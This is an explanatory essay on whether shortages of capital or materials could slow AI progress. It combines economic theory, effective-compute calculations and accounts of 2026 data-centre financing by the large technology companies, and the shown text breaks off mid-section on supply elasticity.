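# Can a shortage of capital or materials slow AI progress?

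## What is in dispute, and how money turns into AI progress

Developing and running AI takes computation, which companies have to buy. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Researchers need more chips to test ideas, and still more are needed to answer customers' questions once the model is finished. The chips sit in data centres that use large amounts of electricity, and the company usually pays for all of this well before it earns the money back from customers. A shortage of capital or materials might therefore slow AI progress.

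Some people think a shortage of capital or materials could not slow AI progress, or not for long. They argue that money is a human convention and that even raw materials are useful only to people who know what to do with them, so a society that wants AI badly enough will find the means. Others reply that chips, power and savings are limited at any given moment and that lenders expect repayment, so AI advances at the pace capital allows. There is a good deal of truth in both views, but the two sides often mean different things by "capital". It can refer to banknotes, loans or machines, and fixing a shortage of one may do nothing for a shortage of another.

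### Why capital might not be the limit

The argument starts from what money is. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle asked how a piece of paper can pay a debt when nothing in its physical make-up gives it that ability. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (Larue, 2022) summarises his answer as "X counts as Y in C". A printed slip (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C) because people there collectively recognise it as one. That recognition lets the holder buy things, settle debts and taxes, and pay people to work. If agreement creates money, it can also create more of it, and a central bank needs no mine or factory to do so. So when a project stalls only for lack of money, people could remove the obstacle by deciding to.

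John Maynard Keynes made the practical version of this point in a BBC talk on 2 April 1942, which Tooze quotes at length in *Chartbook on Shutdown*. Keynes described an eminent architect who dismissed the plans for rebuilding London by asking where the money was to come from. Keynes asked him whether there would be enough bricks, steel, cement and builders. The architect thought there would, so Keynes asked why they shouldn't be put together to make houses. Later in the talk he said, "Anything we can actually do we can afford." Applied to AI, this means that if the chip factories, electricians and power stations exist, a lack of money is a poor reason to leave them idle.

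Steel and cement can still run out even if money cannot. The first side can answer with the work of Erich Zimmermann, an economist who in 1933 defined resources as "the environment in the service of man", which the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology counts among the earliest and best-known definitions. Zimmermann separated resources from matter that is simply there, which he called "neutral stuff", according to Political Capitalism's *Capitalism at Work*. For most of history, crude oil was a black liquid that seeped out of the ground in some places. It became a resource in the modern sense only when people learned to refine it and to build lamps and engines that burned it. On this view, growing knowledge creates resources, and Wesley Mitchell, an economist who helped Zimmermann polish the theory, called knowledge "the mother of other resources". If so, a technology that produces knowledge,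 such as AI, should speed up the creation of resources, and AI progress would loosen the limits that hold it back.

History gives this optimism some support. *Resourceship* (Bradley, 2007) describes how William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that England would run short of cheap coal. Jevons assumed that demand would grow by 3.5% a year and foresaw a "threatening" rise in fuel costs, perhaps within a lifetime. Inflation-adjusted coal prices hardly changed. Minerals in general have not behaved like a fixed stock either. Harold Hotelling showed in 1931 that the price of a known and fixed stock, minus the cost of extraction, should rise at the rate of interest. Bradley cites a 1998 survey by Jeffrey Krautkraemer, which found that the data mostly don't fit this prediction.

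Bradley advocates the Austrian school of economics, which puts great weight on entrepreneurs, but in his own account of coal he gives know-how only part of the credit. Demand grew more slowly than Jevons had assumed, by 3% a year until 1880, then 2%, then less than 1%. Other domestic fuels began to replace coal only when oil and gas came from the North Sea in the late 1960s, a century after the warning. The episode is good evidence against forecasts that treat a stock as fixed. It is much weaker evidence that ingenuity relieves a shortage quickly once it starts to have an effect, and whether a shortage slows AI progress depends mostly on how quickly it is relieved.

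Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, takes the argument to its extreme. "Money won't matter in 2036," he told The Economist in July 2026 (Addeh, 2026, *Elon Musk Predicts Money Won’t Be Relevant in 10 Years*). In the same interview, also described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, he reasoned that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, and that robots and AI will produce more of both than anyone could consume. On a podcast in 2025 he had called money a "database for labor allocation" (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*). By that definition, money has no use once machines do the work, because there is no labour left to allocate.

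### Why it might be the limit after all

Musk's forecast concerns a world that already has its robots. It doesn't address who pays for the chips and factories needed before then, when a lack of capital could slow AI progress. Musk has also conceded that some limits will remain. "There will still be constraints like electricity and mass," he said at an investment forum in November 2025, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash* (2025). Builders of data centres are already bidding against one another for electricity. As long as people and machines could use more electricity than there is, there has to be a way to decide who gets it, and prices are the usual way. Royle raises the same problem for households, asking who would get the larger home in the better location.

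Even very capable AI seems unlikely to remove the need for prices. When many parties with different aims trade, whether they are people or programs, prices convey what is scarce and how much others want it. Even if output grew a thousandfold, it would still be finite. A single planner running the whole economy might do without money, but for each use of a resource it would still need some internal measure of the value of the alternatives it gives up, and that measure would serve much of the same purpose as a price. Some defenders of capital go further and expect it to matter more as AI improves. A rich company today cannot easily buy first-rate research, because talented people are few, hard to recognise and often unwilling to be hired. Anyone with enough chips could run many copies of an AI researcher, so money would buy results more reliably than it does now.

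Keynes also supports this side of the argument. In the same talk he warned that "the physical possibilities of supply are very far from unlimited", and he defined inflation as demand that exceeds them. He guessed that Britain might afford £600 million to £800 million a year for building after the war. That figure measured how much work the building industry could take on, because, he said, "You cannot improvise a building industry suddenly". He thought almost anything was possible in the long run, but he advised against rushing.

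Mainly Macro's *Is it true that “anything we can actually do we can afford”?* (2021), a post on an economics blog, takes Keynes's "we" to mean the government and notes that he was speaking after years of mass unemployment. An AI company cannot tax or issue money, and it may want to expand when electricians and chip factories are already busy. The post adds that the inflation of the 1960s and 1970s showed Keynes's limit to be tighter than he thought, because prices can start to rise before everyone has a job. Central banks now respond to such inflation by raising interest rates, so a government that tried to pay for data centres with new money in a fully employed economy could make loans more expensive for the private companies that build them.

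Suppose that chipmakers can deliver one million advanced chips this year, no matter how much buyers offer. If buyers have $30 billion to spend on them, each chip sells for $30,000. If the government gives the buyers another $30 billion, the factories still deliver one million chips, and the price rises to $60,000. This is consistent with Searle's account. Larue notes that being recognised as money is not enough to make something money; it must also work as money, and how well it works depends on what sellers have to sell. The higher price does eventually have an effect, because it gives chipmakers a reason to build another factory. The second position is therefore strongest over months to a few years, and weaker over longer periods.

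Savers also affect the pace of AI progress. Someone who puts $1,000 into a data centre gives up $1,000 worth of goods today, and normally does so only if they expect to have more later. When the return looks doubtful, savers ask for a higher one or keep their money. In late October 2026 Musk wrote on X that saving for the distant future is "pointless" because such abundance is on the way, as Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026) reports. If savers took that advice and spent their income on holidays and cars, less labour and material would be free for data centres, and the abundance he predicts would arrive later.

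### Four different shortages

A company that wants to build a data centre for 100,000 chips may be unable to because the economy is short of money itself, meaning claims that people accept in payment because others accept them. In such an economy, shops sell too little, firms lay off workers, and machines stand idle even though people want what they could make. Britain was in something like this state between the wars, and Searle's and Keynes's arguments are about this kind of shortage. A government and its central bank can end it fairly quickly. It seldom stops a data centre from being built in a country with a working central bank and low unemployment.

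More plausibly, the company lacks finance, the transfer of savings to those who want to invest them. Companies tend to spend their own profits first and seek the rest from lenders and shareholders, who may decide that they won't get their money back. Printing more money does little to change their minds about one borrower. The state can lend in their place or guarantee the loan, but that moves the risk to taxpayers without reducing it. Like money, finance depends on what people believe about each other, and a change of mood can increase or cut off the supply within weeks. But unlike the belief that gives a dollar bill its value, a lender's belief is a forecast of the company's income, which can prove wrong. The second position's argument about savers and returns is about finance in this sense.

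The company may have its loan and still wait two years for chips, or for the transformers that connect the site to the grid. It then faces a shortage of capital goods, which are goods made to produce other goods. As in the case of the million chips, extra money raises the price now and the supply later. Know-how helps to the extent that a better design gets more computation out of the same factory.

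The last category is natural resources, such as copper, gas, water and land. Zimmermann's theory applies most directly to these, and the record Bradley describes supports it over decades. Even so, when builders complain about copper, the cause is more often an unfinished mine, refinery or power line, which is again a shortage of capital goods, and rarely a lack of known deposits.

The shortage that matters is of the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output now when more of the others would not. Prices and inventories usually show which input that is. If chipmakers have full order books and can charge what they like, chips are the constraint, and further loans to AI companies mostly enrich the chipmakers. If chips pile up unsold while lenders turn AI companies away, finance is the constraint. The constraint can also change, since a company that gets enough chips may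 then lack the power to run them. Evidence that AI companies could raise more money is therefore not enough to show that AI would progress faster with it.

### From dollars to capability

Money goes through several stages before it produces a more capable model. It first buys chips, along with the memory, cables, cooling, buildings and electricity they need to run. The chips provide compute, the amount of computation available for training, running or experimenting with models. This amount equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed that engineers manage to use, and the time they run. With round, assumed figures, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

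What those operations are worth depends on the methods. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation, through better model designs, better training data and better training procedures, and the name for this is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs only a third of the compute that the old one needed, then a company with unchanged chips is as well off as if it had tripled them and kept the old method. The three influences multiply together into what people in the field call effective compute:

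effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors, spending and compute per dollar, are less independent than they look in the formula. In the example of the million chips, buyers doubled their spending, but the price of a chip also doubled, so compute per dollar halved and effective compute did not change. The formula is therefore consistent with both positions. More spending raises effective compute as long as the supply of chips and power can grow in response, and has no effect when it can't.

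Now suppose, for illustration, that spending grows 3.5-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 3.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 14.7-fold a year. Suppose investors then lose confidence and the company spends the same amount every year from then on. If the other two factors keep growing at the same rates, effective compute still grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year. Progress that used to take one year now takes *t* years, where 4.2<sup>*t*</sup> = 14.7, so *t* = ln 14.7 / ln 4.2, or about 1.9. The doubling time of effective compute rises from about three months to a little under six.

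Other assumptions about spending give other results, with compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency growing as before:

| Spending, each year | Effective compute, each year | Time for one former year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| grows 3.5-fold | × 14.7 | 1 year |
| doubles | × 8.4 | 1.3 years |
| stays the same | × 4.2 | 1.9 years |
| halves | × 2.1 | 3.6 years |

Even the company whose budget halves every year keeps gaining. But rising spending accounts for 47% of the growth in the example, measured in logarithms, and a spending freeze would remove that entire share, so the example doesn't prove the first position right.

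Two assumptions bias the 1.9-year estimate in opposite directions. The first is that a company has only the compute that one year's budget buys. Chips last for several years, so a company with a frozen budget keeps its old ones while it adds new ones. Before the freeze, its purchases of compute were growing 4.9-fold a year (3.5 × 1.4). In the first frozen year they grow only 1.4-fold, but if no chip wears out, the total stock still grows about 2.1-fold, and the company takes about a year and a half to make what used to be a year's progress. After that the old chips help less, and progress slows towards the pace in the simple calculation.

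The other assumption, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year without extra compute, is more doubtful because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on chips. If the freeze halved the pace of their discoveries, so that efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year, the 1.9 years would become three.

The last stage, from effective compute to capability, is the least predictable. As a rough rule, multiplying effective compute by a given factor improves what models can do by a similar amount each time, so growth factors matter more than absolute amounts. But the size of the improvement differs between tasks, and a company can also run short of good training data or people who know how to use the chips.

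### What would count as slowing

People who say that a lack of capital would "slow" AI can mean a lower rate of progress, a one-time delay or a complete halt. With a lower rate, capability falls further and further behind where it would have been. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months, and that the frozen budget lengthens the doubling time in the same proportion as in the example, to seven and a half months. After two years, capability would have grown about ninefold instead of 64-fold, and it would take three years and nine months to reach the 64-fold level.

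A delay, by contrast, does not grow over time. If all progress stopped for six months and then resumed at the old pace, every later milestone would come six months late. At any date after the pause, capability would be lower by a factor of 2.8 than it would have been otherwise.

It would be hard for a lack of capital alone to halt AI progress. On the assumed figures, the effective compute that a year's budget buys stops growing only if spending falls by about 76% every year. Even then, the company could keep using the chips it already had. Anyone who expects a capital shortage to stop progress altogether also needs a reason to think that hardware and algorithms would stop improving.

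A reasonable threshold for a slowdown that matters is that a given capability arrives at least a year later than it otherwise would have. A shorter delay can matter to a single company. When capability doubles every four months, a company six months behind its rivals is one and a half doublings behind and may lose its customers. For the world at large, calendar time is a better measure than doublings, because legislatures, courts, safety researchers and people learning a new trade do not work faster merely because AI does. A six-month delay would help them little, but a two-year delay would help somewhat.

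That test is hard to meet. In the simple version of the example, spending would have to stay frozen for a little over two years to put AI a year behind its old schedule. A one-year freeze, followed by the old rate of growth, would delay AI by five to six months. If investors regained confidence and raised spending straight to the level it would have reached without the freeze, most of that delay would disappear. The rest would come from what researchers failed to learn because they could not run some experiments in the meantime.

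## Paying for data centres in 2026

Spending on data centres roughly doubled in 2026. It outgrew the companies' profits, which had paid for most of it until then, so they had to turn to lenders and shareholders for the rest.

Five companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers, account for most of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash their business brings in before that spending, and free cash flow is what remains afterwards. A company with negative free cash flow has to run down its savings, borrow or sell shares.

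### Cash first, then loans, then shares

Companies tend to use these sources in a fixed order, because each usually costs more than the one before. Managers can spend retained cash without convincing anyone outside the company, but it still has a cost, because shareholders could have taken it as a dividend and invested it elsewhere.

A company that borrows has to convince a lender. The lender knows less about the project than the managers do and gains nothing if it does better than expected, so it charges for risks it cannot check. Each further loan also makes the company more likely to default, so the interest rate rises as the debt grows.

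Issuing new shares is usually the most expensive way to raise money. Suppose managers know a share in their company is worth $100. Buyers suspect managers like to sell shares when the price is too high, so they offer only $90. To raise $9 billion, the company has to issue 100 million shares worth $10 billion, and its existing shareholders lose the difference.

In *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn applied this order to AI, using a graph adapted from a 1988 paper by Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen. The horizontal axis shows how much finance a company uses, and the vertical axis shows what it costs. The supply line starts low and flat while the company can use its own cash. When the cash runs out, the line steps up to the cost of debt, climbs as the company borrows more, and then reaches the cost of new shares. The demand line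 slopes downwards because a company starts with its most profitable projects. The company invests up to the point where the lines cross.

Chinn wrote in August that the hyperscalers had until then been able to fund their investment themselves, so a rise in bond yields hardly affected what they built. In 2026 their investment grew to the point where they need outside money, and higher borrowing costs can now reduce how much they invest. This gives lenders an influence over the largest builders that they did not have before. Younger companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have always depended on outside money.

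### Spending overtakes cash flow

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the five companies' capex from their filings and forecasts and compared it with the US economy:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
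| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

For comparison, they put the peak of telecommunications investment in the late 1990s at about 1.5% of GDP. The percentages are rough, because the companies also build abroad. Econbrowser cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that $581 billion of the hyperscalers' 2026 investment will be made in the United States, which would be about 1.8% of GDP. The totals also include some warehouses and offices and leave out smaller builders, which spent about $38 billion in 2025.

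Operating cash flow also grew, but much more slowly than spending. Slashpage's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* summarises an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that spending was rising by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, so spending could overtake cash flow as early as the third quarter of 2026. In June, South (2026) gave the same growth rates in *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* and added that Amazon had spent $44 billion in the first quarter against $26 billion of operating cash flow.

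The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh reached a similar result in a paper for the Brookings Institution. He expected the five companies' combined capex to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, Mint reports. Among the five, Microsoft's free cash flow was still firmly positive in the summer, while Alphabet's had just turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to a Yahoo Finance article that a reader quoted under Chinn's post.

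Why would profitable companies spend on this scale? Wachter and Wachter assume that they expect it to pay, and work out how productive AI would have to become for that to be true. A company that wants to maximise its profit adds capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z<sup>1−α</sup>K<sup>α</sup>

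where K is capital, z is productivity and α is the share of output that goes to capital. The return on an extra unit of capital is then α(z/K)<sup>1−α</sup>. If K rises while z stays the same, that return falls, and the extra capital isn't worth buying. It stays level only if productivity rises in proportion to capital.

Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' planned investment through 2027 that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030. When they also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years, the addition can reach 58 points by 2030.

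The estimate measures what companies expect, and companies can be wrong. A company might also build because it fears losing its customers to a rival, in which case its spending is weaker evidence of what AI will add to the whole economy. More important for the question of capital, the model assumes that the required return is fixed, as if investors around the world would supply any amount at that return. The paper therefore can't show that capital is plentiful, because the model assumes it is. If investors in fact demand a higher return as companies seek more capital, a company that still builds must expect even greater gains than Wachter and Wachter calculate.

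### Who carries the debt

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026) examines where the outside money for data centres comes from. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. The hyperscalers mostly pay for the equipment themselves. Outside lenders often finance 70% to 80% of the value of the buildings and power connections.

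He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers' additional computing needs would require about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, would supply about $800 billion, far more than ordinary corporate bonds would. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, had noted the same shift from cash flow to debt and the rapidly growing role of private credit.

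OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had no public credit rating and could not have borrowed on this scale alone. They rent computing power from hyperscalers, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes them as in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness too. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the loss would pass from the laboratories to the hyperscalers, then to the data centres' owners and their lenders.

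Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how a company can borrow without the debt appearing on its balance sheet. The data centre will have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Meta will rent the site under a series of four-year leases from 2029. It can leave when any lease ends, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference. Accounting rules let Meta keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will certainly have to honour one of them.

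The joint venture pays 6.58% interest. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name at a rate at least one percentage point lower, and that the difference will add over $5 billion in interest. In return, Meta looks less indebted than it is. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. Hyperscalers' reported debt therefore understates what they owe.

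### The autumn of 2026

The pressure became visible on 8 October, when Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by the chip designer Nvidia, withdrew a $5.5 billion stock-market listing and said it would look for private investors instead. It had already cut the price by 25%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Hock Tan Warns AI Investors Are Gambling In A Casino* (2026), a repost of market commentary by writers who had been predicting trouble for a year.

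Four days later Hock Tan, the head of the chip designer Broadcom, spoke at a conference in Singapore. He thought Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory and that capital would be the biggest constraint in the years ahead, Yong reported for Reuters in *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. Hock Tan expected demand for computing to exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030, according to UDN's *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸*, a Taiwanese report based on CNBC's coverage. Lip-Bu Tan, who runs the chipmaker Intel, told the same audience that he worried about the cost of capital and that investors would want a return.

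Broadcom arranges loans that its customers use to buy its chips. Freedom Bunker puts these loans at roughly $145 billion, including $60 billion for Anthropic and more than $50 billion for OpenAI that was still under discussion.

Larry Fink runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In October he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that competition for capital was the greatest he had seen in 50 years in finance, according to *Larry Fink*, a piece on the German site Aktiencheck. He was referring to governments with large deficits and technology companies all wanting to borrow at once. But in Tokyo on 19 November he said that AI was still underfunded and that America needed to invest $7 trillion to $9 trillion in it.

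Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that demand from neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, was "off the charts" but that capital was scarce. His remark is harder to trace, because *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) takes it from a note by the market strategist Ed Yardeni. Huang and Hock Tan both sell more chips when their customers can raise more money.

On 26 October Meta announced that it would raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. According to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), it would raise about $35 billion at once and up to $60 billion through a programme that would probably start in early 2027. The chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to $5 billion of the shares, so some of the money would come from Meta's suppliers. Meta had just reported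 its first negative free cash flow in over a decade, a shortfall of $2.12 billion in the third quarter.

Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities and a strong credit rating, so by the usual order of finance it should have borrowed first. But more debt would have put the rating at risk. Meta also said, in a filing that Ma quotes, that it had enough money for the moment but thought it prudent to raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". When a company raises money early because it expects a shortage, it increases the competition for capital that other companies face.

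Later that week the head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector, Ma reports. Then, on 30 October, the rating agency S&P Global kept Meta's rating at AA-, the fourth-highest grade, but changed its outlook from stable to negative. S&P expected cash deficits of $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending*, and doubted that Meta could earn as much from AI as its peers. Meta disputed this. The Business Times' *Meta’s rating outlook cut to negative by S&P on AI spending* explains that S&P might lower the rating within the next couple of years but was not actively considering it. S&P had already cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk.

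OpenAI had the most trouble raising money. In September it was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At the end of October the Financial Times reported that the target had fallen to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and that some investors had reduced their commitments (cited in NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*). The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion (cited in The Paypers, *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*). Still, OpenAI had already raised $122 billion in March, so investors were reluctant to add to the large sum they had provided that same year.

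Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the week to 20 November, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 8.6%. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

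SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, including the extra shares its banks had an option to buy, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Alphabet offered almost $85 billion of new shares earlier in the year. Together with OpenAI's $122 billion and Anthropic's two sales, that makes nearly $400 billion of new equity in one year, although SpaceX will spend part of its money on rockets.

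### Dearer, choosier or short

These events could mean that capital had become more expensive, that investors had become more selective, or that savers had too little left to lend. Each would affect AI progress quite differently.

Capital became more expensive. Brill (2026) writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that yields on investment-grade bonds, those of companies with good credit ratings, were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade. But this affects data centres less than one might expect, because chips lose their value so quickly. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if capital earns a third of output, investors require a return of 10% a year and equipment loses 20% of its value a year, each dollar of equipment has to earn 30 cents a year. If investors require 12% instead, it has to earn 32 cents and companies want about 9% less capital, which is a small reduction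 in an industry whose investment was roughly doubling every year.

Investors also became choosier, and there is more evidence for this than for anything else. Economists call it credit rationing when lenders refuse some borrowers at any interest rate. Lenders may do this because a very high rate mostly attracts desperate or reckless borrowers and makes default more likely. The European bank's limit is a related case, since even a bank with plenty of deposits will stop lending to an industry when too many of its loans depend on that industry's success. Brill reports that lenders now prefer finished data centres to those under construction, and want faster repayment and more collateral. Oracle has had to pay more to borrow, relative to other borrowers, than it did before. Anthropic's reception on the stock market fits the same pattern, since its revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine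 months of 2026, from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran.

A true shortage of savings should hurt good borrowers as well as bad ones, but in late 2026 investment-grade companies paid less than 0.8 percentage points more to borrow than the US government did. This gap, called the spread, compensates lenders for the risk of not being repaid, and it would normally widen if they were overwhelmed with new bonds. It was this narrow even though American companies had issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of the year, almost 30% more than a year earlier. Ma reports that Bank of America analysts also found ample capital for investment-grade firms and for projects that suppliers guarantee.

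Brill adds that hyperscalers' debts had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings had grown by $323 billion. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because he measures earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and depreciation is one of the largest costs for a company that buys chips. The debt figure also leaves out some of what the companies finance through separate vehicles like the one for Hyperion. Brill manages bond funds at Invesco that may hold the debt he writes about, but he says he is keeping cash in reserve because he expects bonds to get cheaper, which gives investors a reason to wait rather than buy.

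In the autumn, weaker companies found it harder to raise money, while the largest kept building. Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capex forecast in October, and Ma reports that a handful of hyperscalers expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. None of the autumn's reports names a data centre that its owner cancelled for lack of money. But small projects can fail without making the news, and if a developer fails to get a loan in November, the effect may not show until two years later, when a building doesn't open.

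### How long savings could keep up

Hyperscalers can't increase their spending by 70% a year for ever, because at some point it would exceed everything the world saves. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and people, companies and governments together save a little over a quarter of it, or about $32 trillion. This is gross saving, meaning income that nobody consumes, before any allowance for equipment that wears out. Starting from $755 billion in 2026, spending would reach that amount after *t* years, where

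t = ln(32,000 / 755) / ln 1.7 ≈ 7.1

That would be in 2033. The saving figure is a round one, but the result hardly depends on it, since a figure one-fifth higher would add only four months. Lower ceilings come sooner:

| Ceiling on the five companies' yearly spending | Amount | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's gross saving | $32 trillion | 7.1 |
| All US private fixed investment, at its 2026 level | $5.5 trillion | 3.7 |
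| One-tenth of the world's gross saving | $3.2 trillion | 2.7 |

The practical limit for AI companies is closer to a tenth of all saving than to the whole. Most saving already goes towards replacing worn-out machines, building houses and covering government deficits, and a good part of it is profit that other companies reinvest in their own business. To attract more of it, AI companies would have to offer higher returns than those other uses, which would raise interest rates for everybody.

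The need for outside money also grows much faster than spending. Suppose capex and operating cash flow are both $755 billion in 2026, and capex keeps growing at 70% a year and cash flow at 23%. The gap between them would be about $355 billion in 2027, over $1 trillion in 2028 and about $2.3 trillion in 2029. The 2029 gap would equal four-fifths of the bonds that all American companies issue in a year at the 2026 pace. Lenders would want to see matching revenue long before then. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and that they will get no more than $3.6 trillion from AI, Ma reports.

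Few forecasters expect growth to stay at 70%. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies growth of 44%, and the figures in Ma's article imply more than 25%. According to Mint, Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo said most investors expected a meaningful slowdown in 2028. Brill thinks hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029, partly because capex will grow more slowly.

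Under the earlier assumptions about compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, if spending growth fell from 70% to 25%, progress that used to take a year would take about 14 months. If spending stopped growing altogether, the same progress would take a little over 16 months, and spending would have to stay flat for about 3.7 years to put AI a year behind. The earlier example needed only about two years because it assumed 3.5-fold growth, which contributes more to progress than 70% growth does. As before, the delay would be longer if researchers found better methods more slowly with fewer new chips.

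### If investors want profits sooner

A bear market, or long fall in share prices, might slow AI progress even if every planned data centre went ahead. According to an argument from the spring of 2025, most investors are betting on the next Google or Meta, and few on an AI that transforms the world. They tolerate losses while prices rise, but in a bear market they would want profits, and the laboratories would move people and chips from research to products. An AI that does the work of an AI researcher earns little until it is nearly finished, whereas one that answers customers' complaints can earn money now. The two need different skills, so work on customer service would do little to advance an AI researcher.

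Valuations at the time gave the argument some support. Investors valued OpenAI, with its famous consumer brand, at about four times as much as Anthropic. They valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, at about half as much as Anthropic. If they had been paying for the chance of transformative AI, the gaps should arguably have been smaller.

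By November 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion when OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Israel National News reports that one of the main sources of Anthropic's growth was Claude Code, a tool that helps people write software. AI researchers write a lot of software, so a company that improves such a tool for its customers also speeds up its own research. Pressure for profits would therefore reduce research less than the argument assumed, though it could still leave projects with no product in sight short of money.

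Investors also have limited power to force a change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, survived his board's attempt to remove him in 2023, and shareholders who dislike his plans can do little except refuse to invest more. A company such as Google can keep paying for frontier research with profits from its other businesses. If independent laboratories could no longer raise money, such companies might absorb them, which would change who does the research more than how much gets done.

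The more ambitious reply is that if the United States and China each feared losing the lead in AI to the other, they would use public money when private investors stopped paying. State money is already involved in a small way. A group from the United Arab Emirates that includes MGX, a state-backed fund, was likely to be the largest investor in OpenAI's autumn round, according to NDTV Profit. But OpenAI still had to reduce its target, and a fund that invests for profit may become cautious when other investors do.

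A government that cared more about winning than about returns could accept losses that private lenders would not, and it can usually borrow more cheaply than any company. But it might take months or years to decide, and it would be borrowing from many of the same savers. Government deficits were already part of the competition Fink described. Even with government loans, the laboratories would still need somebody to sell them chips and connect them to the grid.

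## Chips, memory and electricity in 2026

A company that has raised money still has to find suppliers with chips, memory and electricity to sell. If spending more mostly gets the company more of these, then its main limit was money, but if it mostly raises prices and lengthens queues, the main limit was the supply of materials.

### What doubled spending buys

Usually extra spending does some of both, and the mix depends on how strongly supply responds to price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, ε, roughly the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. In the simplest version, with the price P and the quantity Q both starting at 1,

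Q = P<sup>ε</sup>

Buyers then spend PQ = P<sup>1+ε</sup> in total. If they double their spending, the price rises by a factor of 2<sup>1/(1+ε)</sup> and the quantity by a factor of 2<sup>ε/(1+ε)</sup>.

In the first few months chipmakers can do little except run their existing plants harder, so ε might be 0.2. After two years, when some new production lines have opened, it might be 2. Both values are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on time:

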